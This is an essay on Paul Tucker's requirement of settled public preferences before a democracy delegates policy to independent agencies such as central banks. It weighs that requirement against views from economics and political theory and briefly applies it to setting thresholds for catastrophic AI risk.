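# Settled Public Preferences as a Condition for Delegating Policy to Independent Agencies

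## Independent agencies and the requirement of settled goals

An independent agency is a public body that controls its own policy tools and that the law shields from the day-to-day politics of the executive and the legislature. Central banks are the most familiar kind. In most rich democracies, a committee of appointed officials sets the interest rate that influences the cost of mortgages and business loans, and voters who dislike the result cannot vote the committee out. Other independent agencies regulate financial firms, broadcasters, or water and electricity companies. All of them raise the question of when a democracy may hand a policy to people whom voters cannot remove.

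The best-known recent account of when to delegate policy to independent agencies is *Unelected Power* (2018), by Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. One of his conditions is that the public already has broad and lasting agreement on the policy's purpose. Without that agreement, in his view, elected politicians should keep the decision, however much expert advice they need.

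In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker observed that voters who are angry with a government can replace it and still believe in the system that produced it. They cannot vote out central bankers and regulators. He worries that when these officials fail badly, as many did before the 2008 financial crisis, voters may direct some of their anger at the system itself.

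Tucker also rejects the usual defense of these bodies, that they know more than politicians do, because an expert body could publish its advice and leave a minister or a president to decide. He argues that the value of credible commitment can instead justify insulation, the legal protections that keep elected politicians from steering an agency day to day. A credible commitment is a promise about future policy that people believe because those who carry it out have little reason to break it.

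### Three marks of independence

Tucker identifies an independent agency by three features. Its officials control the tools of the policy, so nobody else in government can routinely reverse their decisions. They have job security. The agency also has its own budget, or at least does not have to ask the legislature for money every year, because legislators could use an annual budget vote to extract a change of policy.

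Few American bodies have all three. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is an executive agency, so the president has day-to-day leverage over it, which Tucker thinks lends its decisions some democratic cover. He calls the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock and bond markets, semi-independent. Its commissioners have traditionally had some distance from the president, but Congress votes on its budget each year, so it has to be sensitive to shifts in congressional opinion. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, meets the full definition, as do several British regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom.

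Lawyers and journalists in the United States commonly use "independent agency" more loosely, for any body whose leaders the president cannot dismiss at will. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, blamed this habit for a debate that is voluminous but impoverished. An agency can meet the stricter definition even if it should not be independent. Tucker counted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as it stood in 2018, as fully independent, but thought it should not have been, because a single official held too much power under objectives that were too vague.

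In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down the rule that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, meaning for a fault such as neglect of duty. Governors of the Federal Reserve keep that protection under *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), described the governors' protection as the only exception so far to a general rule that presidents may remove high-level executive officers at will.

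*Slaughter* directly concerned one commission, but dozens of others have similar statutory protections. The same service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission in this way if it wields executive power, which includes writing binding rules for private parties and suing to enforce them. A new American regulator with those powers would presumably be covered too. Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts, which would slow a president down but would not make the agency independent in Tucker's sense.

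The Court spared the Federal Reserve on historical grounds, because it saw the central bank as the successor to the national banks that early Congresses had kept at a distance from politics. Tucker's test instead concerns what a democracy ought to insulate, regardless of what its constitution permits.

### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

Nobody in this debate proposes that officials choose their own goals. Suppose a legislature gives a central bank the goal of keeping inflation at 2 percent a year. The bank then sets the interest rate it thinks is likely to achieve that goal, and adjusts the rate at its meetings as its forecasts change. Economists say that such a bank has instrument independence but not goal independence.

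A legislature can define the goal more or less tightly, and Tucker distinguishes three ways of drafting a monetary law. The legislature could set a numerical target for inflation, which he calls a rule for the objective. It could set a formula for the interest rate, which he calls a rule for the instrument. Or it could set a loose standard, such as price stability and full employment over the medium to long term.

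Tucker favors an objective that outsiders can check. If the standard is vague, officials end up filling in the goal themselves, and the commitment hardly binds anyone. A formula for the interest rate would leave officials little to decide, but most such formulas depend on an estimate of the "equilibrium real interest rate", and Tucker doubts that legislators could explain that idea to voters. He expects they could explain why low and stable inflation is a good thing. This matters to him because the legislature answers to voters for the design of the arrangement, and it cannot do so if its members do not understand what they have delegated.

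### Tucker's seven criteria

The full list of conditions runs to seven. In the version that Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from the book, a democracy should entrust a policy to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if the following hold (in plainer words than Tucker's):

1. The legislature can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
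3. Politicians would have trouble committing themselves credibly to a policy on which society has settled.
4. There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and a community of experts outside the agency can judge how it uses them.
5. The officials will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about society's values, and their decisions will not shift political power to any great extent.
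6. The legislature has committees able to oversee the agency's work and, as a separate matter, to ask whether the whole arrangement is working.
7. The society honors people who do such a job faithfully, so that officials have a reputation to lose if they drift from the goal.

Readers differ on how strictly to interpret Tucker's seven conditions. Money and Banking, a commentary site on finance, presents them as necessary and sufficient. The American Interest's reviewer of Tucker's book thought them demanding and perhaps rarely satisfied, and read them as a guide to good practice, since legislatures will keep delegating whatever theorists tell them. Tucker's own wording, "only if", is stricter. In a 2018 lecture on the book at Columbia University, he said that an independent agency running a policy that cannot meet his principles creates a legitimacy problem with no remedy, whereas it is "sensible"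 for politicians to run such a policy. When politicians keep control of a policy that could meet the principles, he argued, the public forgoes the better results an agency might have delivered.

The lecture also reduced the criteria to three, the first being "broadly settled public preferences" about the purpose of the policy. In the longer list, this is the requirement that preferences be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. The social cost part is easier to understand, because insulation takes a decision out of ordinary politics and it would be odd to accept that loss over something trivial. Runaway inflation and bank collapses are serious enough to meet this requirement.

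The requirement that preferences be stable matters more because other criteria depend on it, including the requirement that the legislature specify the goal. A legislature could write an exact target into law by a majority of one, over the objections of half the country, and the next legislature could repeal it. The goal would be specific but not settled. Public agreement can also exist without a specific goal. Nearly everyone wants safe food, but an inspector can't enforce that wish without a numerical standard. An agency therefore needs both the public's agreement and a text precise enough to show what the public has agreed to.

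Credible commitment also requires settled preferences, because there must be a goal to commit to. A politician who abandons a policy that voters still want is giving way to short-term pressure, but one who changes course when voters have changed their minds, or never made them up, may be doing what a representative should.

The ban on big value choices is the hardest to satisfy without public agreement. When the public is split over a goal and the legislature delegates anyway, officials have to choose between the camps. The American Interest's reviewer cites Tucker's example of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which Congress created in July 2008 to oversee the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its tasks were to extend home ownership, limit downside risks and protect the stability of the financial system. These aims conflict, and Congress left the agency to balance them, though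 any balance makes some households better off at the expense of others.

### Financial stability and environmental policy

Tucker illustrates settled preferences by contrasting economic stability with environmental policy. He wrote in The Regulatory Review that there are no serious calls for high and volatile inflation or for more financial crises, whereas the constituency for environmental policy is, "putting it mildly, fractured." A central bank can therefore be insulated from politics as it pursues stability, but an environmental regulator should stay within reach of elected politicians.

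American air pollution regulation more or less fits that advice. Congress told the EPA to set standards "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety". The statute does not settle how wide a margin is adequate, and since the EPA is an executive agency, a new president can push it toward a different answer. In Tucker's view, this is roughly as it should be while the public remains divided.

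Environmental policy and financial stability differ less than this contrast suggests, however. Hardly anyone campaigns for dirtier air or bank failures. People disagree about how much they would give up for the environment, in higher prices or lost jobs, and a similar question arises in finance, where stricter safety rules for banks may mean less lending. Money and Banking points out that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform law of 2010, did not quantify how resilient the financial system should be. Tucker accepts that this is a gap. He wants elected politicians to decide, or at least approve, the degree of resilience that regulators aim for, given any long-run trade-offs. A general dislike of crises is therefore not enough to make financial stability ready for delegation, because someone with a democratic mandate still has to decide how much stability to aim for.

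### Blinder's proposal

The criteria are also a reply to a bolder idea that the economist Alan Blinder put forward in *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), a *Foreign Affairs* essay written soon after he stepped down as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. Blinder had often defended the Fed's independence on three grounds: monetary policy is technical, its effects take a long time to arrive, and fighting inflation hurts well before it helps, which tempts politicians thinking about the next election to avoid it. He believed this argument, but it bothered him that it seemed to apply just as well to taxes, health and the environment, all of which politicians kept under their own control.

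Blinder asked whether other policy fields should have independent agencies like the Fed, rather than concluding that the Fed should lose its independence. His main example, which he did not fully endorse, was an independent tax authority. Congress would set the goals, such as whether to tax income or consumption and how much to redistribute. Appointed professionals would design a tax code to meet those goals, either with limited powers to act themselves or by submitting a complete package for a single yes-or-no vote. He also mentioned environmental policy as a candidate.

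Blinder wanted to keep democratic control by having Congress choose the basic goals and be able to take back the power it delegated. He also conceded that technical and moral judgments are hard to separate, even at the Fed. Congress gave the Fed two goals, maximum employment and stable prices. Two members of its rate-setting committee who agree on every forecast may still vote differently because one of them cares more about unemployment.

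Tucker objects that Blinder's reasoning has no natural limit. Every part of government has commitment problems, so if these were enough to justify insulation, legislatures could delegate almost everything. The criteria set a limit. Tax policy fails them because deciding who pays is entirely a distributional choice, and environmental policy fails them because the public does not agree on its purpose.

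Blinder and Tucker differ most on what gives a delegated goal its authority. For Blinder, a vote in Congress is enough, provided Congress can reverse it. Tucker also requires the goal to have support across parties and among the public before officials are insulated from politics.

### Thresholds for AI

The same disagreement bears on how governments should handle catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm, up to human extinction. Proposals for controlling this risk usually involve a limit, such as a risk threshold or a capability threshold. A risk threshold is the highest probability of a given severity of harm that whoever sets the threshold will accept. As a hypothetical example, a government might forbid any AI model with more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a thousand people. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a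 model's developer must add safeguards or halt, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

A politically independent expert agency seems well suited to setting either kind of limit, because few legislators have the technical knowledge and competing companies have reasons to want the limit loosened later. But the limit also determines how much danger everyone else must live with, and it is far from obvious that the public agrees on an acceptable level of danger the way it agrees about inflation.

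## The argument for the requirement, premise by premise

Tucker's requirement of public agreement follows from an argument about what insulation costs a democracy and what it offers in return. The argument has five premises:

1. Insulating officials takes away the voters' power to dismiss the people who govern them, so it needs a special justification.
2. Expertise does not supply that justification, because experts can advise politicians in public and leave the decision to them.
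3. Credible commitment can supply it.
4. Commitment benefits the public only if the goal is the public's own and is likely to stay so.
5. Insulating a disputed goal therefore entrenches one side of the dispute.

If all five premises hold, a legislature should insulate officials only after the public has settled on the goal. Some critics think this conclusion is too strict, and others think it leaves too much to officials.

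### Voters lose the power to dismiss

The first premise allows delegation but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to insulate officials. Some critics would go further, including the economist Paul Samuelson, who told Congress in 1964 that an independent Federal Reserve was incompatible with democratic government because elected politicians should be able to reverse what unelected officials decide.

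The philosopher Jens van ’t Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), calls this "Samuelson's principle" and rejects it. He argues that there are too few elected officials to make every political choice, and that a consistent ban on delegating such choices would also abolish independent competition authorities and stop governments from leaving the conduct of a war to the military. His decisive point is that whether to delegate monetary policy is itself a political question, and a ban would prevent voters from choosing an arrangement they may well want.

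Even if delegation is an ordinary democratic choice, van ’t Klooster too demands a special justification for it. He assumes that elected governments should have the final say over economic policy unless there is a good argument against it. Elections authorize a government to act when citizens' moral beliefs conflict. Political parties collect information from across society, while a committee of experts hears mainly from other experts. Politicians also need a stable coalition of voters, which forces them to consider those voters' interests. A government that gives up its final say loses some of these advantages and owes the public an explanation.

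In a later handbook chapter (*Central Banks*, 2025), van 't Klooster pointed out that democratic objections to central bankers are selective. Private bankers are also unelected, and their decisions about who gets a loan and on what terms help determine which industries grow. This may be a good reason to supervise private lenders more closely, but a legislature still has to explain why it has put a public power beyond the voters' reach.

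### Experts as advisers

Tucker, who proposes published advice as an alternative, may underrate how hard it is to advise a minister well. Evidence about the economy is often inconclusive, and van ’t Klooster notes that advisers find it difficult to communicate it without mixing in their own values. A minister who does not understand how interest rates affect jobs and prices would struggle to separate the evidence from the values.

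Officials may also do a technical job better than politicians would. The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini reached this conclusion in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), using a mathematical model in which the result of a policy is the sum of luck and the policymaker's ability and effort. Outsiders see only the result. A politician wants a result just good enough to win reelection, while an official wants to appear as able as possible to professional peers, who may offer a better job later.

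On a simple task, either the politician or the official might work harder. When people's ability to do the task varies widely, a good result is stronger evidence of the official's talent, so the official has more reason to work for it. In the model, the official's effort rises with the share of the variation in results that comes from ability instead of luck, σ²(ability) / [σ²(ability) + σ²(luck)], where σ² is the variance. The politician works less, because reelection now depends more on the politician's ability, and extra effort is less likely to decide the election. Alesina and Tabellini expect ability to vary most on difficult tasks, so they favor officials for highly technical work such as managing the public debt or regulating utilities.

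Expertise is therefore a better reason for letting officials decide than Tucker allows, but it depends on an agreed goal. All the voters in the model want the same result, and the official's peers judge talent by that result. If half the voters wanted the opposite, a "good result" would have no clear meaning, and the peers would have no standard for judging talent. A government can also get some of the benefit without insulating anyone, by using an executive agency.

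### The commitment problem

The third premise draws on Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which showed that a government that chooses the best available policy at every moment can end up worse off than one that has limited its own future choices. This finding helped win them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics.

In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, and it says it will not pay for dams. Builders reason that once the houses exist, protecting them will be sensible. They build, and the government then pays for the dams. Every decision was reasonable when it was made, but the outcome is the one the government wanted to avoid. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented it.

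Inflation works in a similar way. Kydland and Prescott assumed that unemployment depends on the gap between the inflation people expect and the inflation they get:

*u* = *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*)

Here *u* is unemployment, *u*\* is its natural rate (the rate when inflation matches expectations), *x* is actual inflation, *x*ᵉ is expected inflation, and λ is a positive number. One possible reason for the relationship is that firms and workers set prices and wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labor becomes cheaper relative to what firms can charge, and firms hire more people.

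Suppose, with invented numbers, that the natural rate is 5 percent and that each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by half a point.

1. The government promises zero inflation. Workers and firms believe it and set wages for the coming year.
2. With wages fixed, the government has an opportunity. If it lets inflation rise to 4 percent, unemployment falls to 3 percent. Suppose that it stops at 4 percent because any further inflation would do more harm than the extra jobs would do good.
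3. Workers and firms learn from this. The next time the government promises zero inflation, they expect 4 percent and set wages to match.
4. The government now has only bad options. At 4 percent inflation, unemployment is back at 5 percent. At zero inflation, it would rise to 7 percent. The government chooses 4 percent.

The country is left with 4 percent inflation and no extra jobs. If the government had been unable to break its promise, unemployment would still have been 5 percent, but without the inflation. In Kydland and Prescott's version, people foresee this from the start, so unemployment does not fall even for a year.

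The problem can arise even if nobody is foolish, dishonest or shortsighted. Kydland and Prescott stressed that a policymaker could take the entire future into account and still make the same choice. The economist Nancy Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that the problem arises even without conflict between citizens, in a society of identical households with identical tastes.

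This is a problem for anyone who uses the theory to defend independent agencies. An appointed committee that shared the public's goals, and did what seemed best at each meeting, would face the same temptation as the politicians. Job security would not remove that temptation, because elections play no part in the inflation example. Kydland and Prescott suggested legislated rules rather than an agency. Congress would write rules for monetary and fiscal policy that were simple enough for everyone to notice a departure from them, and any new rule would take effect only after two years.

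Insulated officials solve the problem only if they, unlike politicians, have a reason to keep the promise. In an influential 1985 paper, the economist Kenneth Rogoff supplied one by assuming that the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In his essay for The Regulatory Review, Tucker relied on reputation instead. Officials do not have to compete for short-term popularity, and their professional standing can depend on whether they deliver what the law requires.

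Elections create the pre-election temptation that Blinder described, and insulation addresses that problem more directly. Lobbying is another such problem. Alesina and Tabellini (2008), in *Bureaucrats or politicians? Part II*, concluded that officials are preferable where politicians think too much about the short term or where vested interests have a lot at stake. Reviewing Tucker's book, van ’t Klooster notes that its idea of a commitment problem covers both popular pressure and special interests, but he doubts that commitment is the only good reason for creating an independent agency. He may be right, but whatever the reason for creating an agency, including protection from lobbyists, someone still has to decide what goal it should pursue.

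### A goal that lasts

Kydland and Prescott assumed an "agreed-upon, fixed social objective function", meaning a single ranking of outcomes that the whole society accepts and does not revise. They did so to show that the commitment problem arises even under ideal conditions. But they define the best policy as the one that scores highest on this ranking, so if the ranking changes, or if there are several, their proof no longer shows that binding the government makes society better off.

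A simple example shows roughly how stable public preferences must be for the argument to hold. Suppose the public loses 2 units of welfare a year when politicians control a policy, because politicians give in to short-term pressure. An insulated agency avoids this loss, but if the public changes its mind, the agency keeps serving the old goal and the public loses 10 units a year. If *p* is the chance that the public has changed its mind, the average annual loss is 10*p* under the agency, compared with 2 under politicians. Delegation is therefore better only if *p* is below 20 percent.

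The risk grows with time. If the chance of a lasting change of mind is 3 percent each year, the chance that one has happened is about 19 percent after seven years and 22 percent after eight. So unless the legislature reviews its goal, an agency that was worth creating can stop being worth keeping, even if no one made a mistake.

The 20 percent limit is the harm from short-term politics divided by the harm from an outdated goal. If short-term politics did 8 units of harm instead of 2, binding would be better until the chance of a change reached 80 percent. In the case of catastrophic AI risk, someone who expects political pressure on regulators to have terrible results could favor an insulated agency despite serious doubts about what the public will want. On this reasoning, how settled a preference must be depends on what is at stake in each policy.

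Alesina and Tabellini (2003) model the same trade-off more formally in a longer draft of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, which they revised in 2005. In their model, a society writing its constitution thinks it will probably want one task done but may turn out to want another. An official needs instructions in advance, so the society assigns the first task, and the official puts all available effort into it. If the society later wants the second task, that effort goes to the wrong one. A politician waits to see what voters want and then works on that.

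The politician's advantage is greatest when preferences are very uncertain and voters dislike risk. Alesina and Tabellini wrote that delegation to an official "is safe when society's preferences are well known and stable." They used this to explain why many countries have independent central banks but none leave foreign policy to officials. The official's rigidity helps when a society has a commitment problem, because the official will not take the tempting option that voters would reward at the time.

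They also suggested reducing rigidity by letting politicians choose the official's goal and revise it when the public changes its mind. Britain does something like this. Each year the government tells the Bank of England what it understands price stability to mean. But allowing revision weakens the commitment. If a government could raise the inflation target whenever it wanted more jobs, workers and firms would take that into account when they set wages. Revision does the least damage where the goal is already fairly settled, because governments then seldom have reason to use it.

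Tucker's own position contains a tension. On van 't Klooster's reading, Tucker thinks a government can lack credibility merely because it is likely to change its mind about the public interest. If every such change were a commitment problem, the argument would justify insulating policy from democratic politics in general. The fourth premise avoids this result by distinguishing between giving way to pressure and following the public to a new goal. The two can look alike in practice, since a newly elected government will usually claim that the voters have changed their minds.

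### Entrenching one side

In the examples so far, everyone has the same preference and changes it together. Even Alesina and Tabellini's society, whose preferences are uncertain at first, has no internal disagreement once they become known. These examples are therefore about change over time. A public that is divided today also raises the issue of fairness to the losing side.

Using the numbers above, suppose that 15 percent of the public permanently rejects an agency's goal and loses 10 units a year under it, while the other 85 percent lose nothing. The average loss is 1.5 units, less than the 2 units lost under short-term politics, so the agency is worth having by that measure. The average loss would be the same if the whole public faced a 15 percent chance of changing its mind, but then everyone would run the same risk and could accept it beforehand as a fair bet. In the divided society,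 the same people lose every year, and the legislature has made it harder for them to use the ordinary remedy of winning the next election.

Defenders of delegation can answer that all laws do this to some extent. A majority that passes a tax imposes its goal on the minority, and a legislature that has created an agency can abolish it. They can add that real agencies are less rigid than the theory suggests. Van 't Klooster observes that the Federal Reserve stayed out of an international network of central banks concerned with climate change while Donald Trump was president, then announced a few days after Joe Biden won the 2020 election that it would join.

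These are fair points, but they weaken the case for insulation as much as the case against it. A promise is credible only so far as it is hard to reverse. If the next majority could easily rewrite an agency's goal, or if its officials changed with each election, the agency would not entrench anyone's preferences, but workers and firms would have little reason to trust its promises. A legislature cannot firmly commit to a disputed goal without making it harder for opponents to change that goal.

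Another reply is that refusing to insulate an agency from politics also favors one side. When a legislature cannot agree on a pollution limit, for instance, polluters carry on as before. This objection would be serious if an independent agency were the only way to act, but legislators can also set a limit themselves or give the job to an executive agency that the next president can redirect. The losers could then still seek a different policy through an ordinary election.

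### Policies with winners and losers

In *Regulating Europe* (1996), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone offered a different way to decide what can be delegated. He argued that independent experts may run policies that aim at efficiency, which can make everyone better off, but that elected politicians, or administrators who answer directly to them, should decide policies that redistribute, which benefit one group at the expense of another.

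Majone's distinction often leads to the same conclusion as a test of public agreement, since people are more likely to agree on a policy from which they all gain. But the two can lead to different conclusions. A society might agree for generations that workers should pay for the pensions of the old, even though this is redistribution. And people who would all gain from a new airport might still disagree about whether the noise is worth it.

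Alesina and Tabellini's work also complicates the idea that redistribution must stay with politicians. In their 2003 draft, they listed redistributive conflict between large groups of voters as a reason to prefer politicians. By 2007 they thought whether politicians were preferable depended on what instructions the official could receive.

Their 2007 model has three voters and a cake to divide. A politician needs only two votes, and so gives half the cake to each of two voters and nothing to the third. The politician can also work less, because a smaller cake is enough to win two votes. Suppose voters expect a cake of size 6 and have no idea how a challenger would divide it. Each then expects 2 from the challenger on average, and the incumbent can match that for two voters with a cake of only 4.

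An official with orders to divide the cake equally would do better. Voters who do not know whether they will be in the majority prefer such an official to a politician. If nobody can give the official clear orders, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who at least looks after two people out of three. Politicians would never delegate the task, because dividing the cake helps them stay in office.

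Alesina and Tabellini cite some evidence from India. An independent Finance Commission there distributed revenue among the states by criteria such as poverty and need, and a second commission, which included politicians, had a similar job. A 2005 study by the economist Stuti Khemani found that the independent commission's transfers were more consistent with the aim of fairness.

Delegating redistribution can therefore work, but only after someone has decided what counts as a fair share. This is easy in the model because the three voters are identical, so equal shares are the obvious answer. Real voters disagree about whether need, effort or past contributions should count, and until they agree, telling an agency to be fair gives it little guidance.

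Central banks are a harder case, because they affect who gains and who loses even when their goal is stable prices. After the Brexit referendum in 2016 the pound fell, and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It chose not to prevent this, on the grounds that doing so would have put about 250,000 people out of work. Its bond purchases after the financial crisis, known as quantitative easing, raised the price of assets that rich people are more likely to own. According to estimates published by the Bank, these purchases increased the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by around £3,000, and that of the wealthiest tenth by £350,000 on average.

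The philosopher Peter Dietsch (2019) concludes in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* that if independent agencies may not make distributional choices, central banks cannot remain independent. He thinks ending their independence would be as undesirable as leaving the distributive effects of their policies unchecked. He therefore proposes keeping them independent and looking for new institutions to manage the conflict.

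Tucker's criteria are less strict than the ban that Dietsch considers. As van 't Klooster explains in his review, Tucker allows monetary policy to have distributional effects, provided the mandate settles what officials should do when they face a distributional choice. He holds elected governments ultimately responsible for those effects. Van 't Klooster doubts that any mandate could be that precise, because the effects of monetary policy are hard to predict and legislators who updated the mandate often enough to keep up would be running the policy themselves.

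Dietsch's argument is strong against a complete ban on distributional choices. It is weaker against the requirement of public agreement, though it makes that requirement more demanding. If keeping prices stable can mean large gains for the rich or many lost jobs, the public, or its representatives, must agree that prices should be stable and also have some shared view of how much of these effects they will accept.

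### Agreement as a condition or as one consideration

Van ’t Klooster would replace the requirement with a weighing of gains and losses. An elected government that wants to delegate should first ask which policies it would lose the power to pursue, and whether it would have wanted to pursue them. It should then ask how much better policy would be if an agency made it, counting openness and accountability as well as results. If the gain justifies the loss, the government may delegate, even when this leaves political choices to officials. It then has to defend its decision to the voters.

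Public agreement still matters in this scheme, because a government gives up little when it delegates a goal that hardly anyone disputes. Van ’t Klooster uses this point to explain the European Central Bank's changing position. In 1998 its governing council announced in a press release that it would aim for inflation below 2 percent, and in 2003 it changed this to below but close to 2 percent. Few people objected. After the financial crisis, the bank spent €2.6 trillion on bonds by the end of 2018, including bonds issued by oil and gas companies and a low-cost airline. By then economists were arguing about whether 2 percent was the right target, and inequality had become a prominent political issue. Van ’t Klooster concluded that the old justifications for the bank's independence no longer held and that elected governments should rethink its mandate.

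Van ’t Klooster and Tucker would therefore agree about many cases, but they would disagree when the public is divided and the government sincerely believes that an independent agency would serve its aims. Van ’t Klooster would let the government delegate, since voters who dislike the decision can elect someone else, whereas Tucker would not. The weakness of van ’t Klooster's position is that the agency will outlast the government whose aims it was created to serve. Delegating on his terms is safest when a later government can easily undo the arrangement, but an arrangement that is easy to undo offers little commitment.

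Van ’t Klooster also argues that Tucker shows only that an agency meeting all the criteria escapes the usual democratic objections, not that an agency failing one of them is illegitimate. This seems right about some of the criteria. It is hard to believe, for example, that an agency becomes illegitimate because society does not honor its officials enough. Public agreement is different, because the fifth premise identifies a particular group who are harmed when the public does not agree.

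The political theorist Leah Downey objects from the opposite direction. She sees democracy as a system in which the people can steer policy through those they elect. Neither good results nor good explanations, in her view, make up for the loss of this power. A central bank might consult widely, reason carefully and then adopt a policy that nobody can make it change. Downey gives the example of Fed Listens, a program begun in 2019 in which Federal Reserve officials toured the country and asked the public and academics for their views on the Fed's strategy. By her account, they left out Congress, the only body that could make the Fed act differently.

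Downey accepts that officials need discretion, because no legislature can foresee every choice they will face, but she denies that they also need autonomy. She argues that legislators should guide monetary policy actively and at regular intervals, a practice she calls iterative governance. She expects this to improve public debate, since people have more reason to discuss a decision when they have the power to make it.

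The inflation example suggests a possible drawback, since workers and firms who expect legislators to step in once wages are fixed will expect higher inflation from the beginning. How serious this is would depend on what legislators vote on and how often. An annual vote on the inflation target would leave less room for surprises than a monthly vote on interest rates. But Downey's objection would apply even in a country that agreed completely on stable prices, because in her view such a country would still need elected politicians with the power to decide how many jobs to give up for them.

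## What makes a public preference settled

Tucker asks for public preferences that are "reasonably stable" or "broadly settled", but a legislature can't tell from either phrase how to check whether the public has them. A preference must be broadly shared, stable and specific before it can guide an agency. Stability alone isn't enough, because a country can stay evenly divided over abortion for decades. Wide support isn't enough either if people would withdraw it once they saw what they would have to give up.

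### Breadth, stability and specificity

A preference is broad if a large majority of the public shares it, including a majority within each of the main parties and social groups. Suppose a country has two parties of equal size, and 60 percent of the public supports a goal. If 60 percent of each party supports it, neither party has much reason to campaign against it. If 95 percent of one party and 25 percent of the other support it, the total is the same, but the goal may not survive the next change of government.

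A preference is stable if people keep it over time, through events that test it, and when pollsters reword the question. Events are probably the hardest test. Strong support for strict bank regulation in the year after a banking crisis is weak evidence of what people will want after ten years without a crisis, when the rules seem to be making mortgages harder to get.

A specific preference covers both direction and level. Direction is what the public wants more or less of, such as less inflation or fewer floods. Level is how much of it the public wants, given what it would have to give up. Even if everyone agrees on the direction, an agency may not know what to do, because almost every practical decision is about the level.

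### Opinions that look settled

Expert consensus can be mistaken for public agreement. In a podcast interview, Macro Musings' *Paul Tucker on Central Bank Independence and Unelected Power*, the host raised the possible objection that climate experts have reached a consensus. Tucker answered that the preferences that count are the public's. Some Americans wished the EPA had been independent, so that a new president could not have changed its policies, but he pointed out that many others approved of the changes, including people without a vested business interest.

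Silence is another poor guide to whether a preference is settled, because people may say nothing about a policy either because they accept it or because they have never heard of it. The European Central Bank's inflation aim drew little public comment in 1998, but that did not last. Silence is better evidence of acceptance when opponents have had a fair chance to speak and people have already experienced the policy's drawbacks.

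People also answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes". In a 1964 essay, he used a survey that asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues the national totals barely moved, but many individuals switched sides between interviews, apparently at random. Converse concluded that much of the public had no real view on these issues and answered because an interviewer asked. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, replied in 1975 that vague questions could explain much of the switching.

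Steady poll results do not prove that a preference is stable. If everyone in a large country answered a question by tossing a coin, every poll would find the public split about evenly. To learn whether people keep their opinions, a researcher has to ask the same people again.

Psychologists also worry that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Which bet they seemed to prefer depended on whether the experimenters asked them to choose or to name a price.

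Constructed preferences can still have value. Someone who has never thought about flood defenses may form an opinion after an evening studying maps and cost estimates, and then keep it for life. Such preferences become a problem when two fair ways of asking produce different answers, because a legislature could then get the mandate it wanted by choosing how to ask.

### A town that wants flood protection

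A public can agree on the direction of a policy without agreeing on its level. In an invented example, 95 of the 100 people in a riverside town want protection from floods. The council then presents three designs for a flood wall, with the tax increase each would require. The cheapest would hold back a 1-in-100-year flood, meaning that a flood at least that severe has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. The second would hold back a 1-in-1,000-year flood, and the third a 1-in-10,000-year flood.

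Thirty-five people choose the 1-in-100 wall, including the five who would have preferred no wall. Thirty choose 1-in-1,000, and 35 choose 1-in-10,000. Over 50 years, the chance that water comes over the wall at least once is about 40 percent with the cheapest design, 5 percent with the middle one and half a percent with the most expensive.

The middle wall has the fewest supporters, yet it could beat either rival in a vote. It would beat the cheapest wall 65 to 35, with votes from its own 30 supporters and the 35 people who want even more protection. It would beat the most expensive wall by the same margin, because the people who want low taxes prefer the cheaper of the two.

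This is a good reason for the council to build the middle wall, since the town needs a decision and no other design would beat it in a direct vote. But the middle wall is a compromise, and 70 of the 100 people preferred something else. Its win also depends on people's second choices, which a count of first choices doesn't show. Some of the 35 people who favor the most expensive wall may think a half measure is the worst use of money. If 20 of them prefer the cheap wall to the middle one, the cheap wall beats the middle one by 55 to 45.

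The compromise may not last, either. If a bad flood upstream leads 16 people in the middle group to want the strongest wall, that wall will have 51 supporters and beat every other option. An independent flood agency ordered to keep to the 1-in-1,000 standard would then be enforcing a level of protection that was never most people's first choice and that a majority now rejects.

The council would learn more by asking which walls people would accept. If 90 of the 100 said they would accept the middle wall and not campaign to change it, that would be agreement in a useful sense, even though only 30 liked it best. A vote between pairs of options cannot show whether people would accept a wall, because someone who votes for the middle wall may dislike it but dislike the alternative more.

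### Low inflation as the model case

If any policy goal is settled, it should be low inflation, Tucker's own example. Surveys bear him out on the direction.

For *Why Do People Dislike Inflation?* (1997), the economist Robert Shiller surveyed 677 people in the United States, Germany and Brazil. In all three countries, non-economists worried most that inflation lowers the standard of living. They often believed that wages fail to keep up with prices and that certain people or institutions had caused the price rises by behaving badly.

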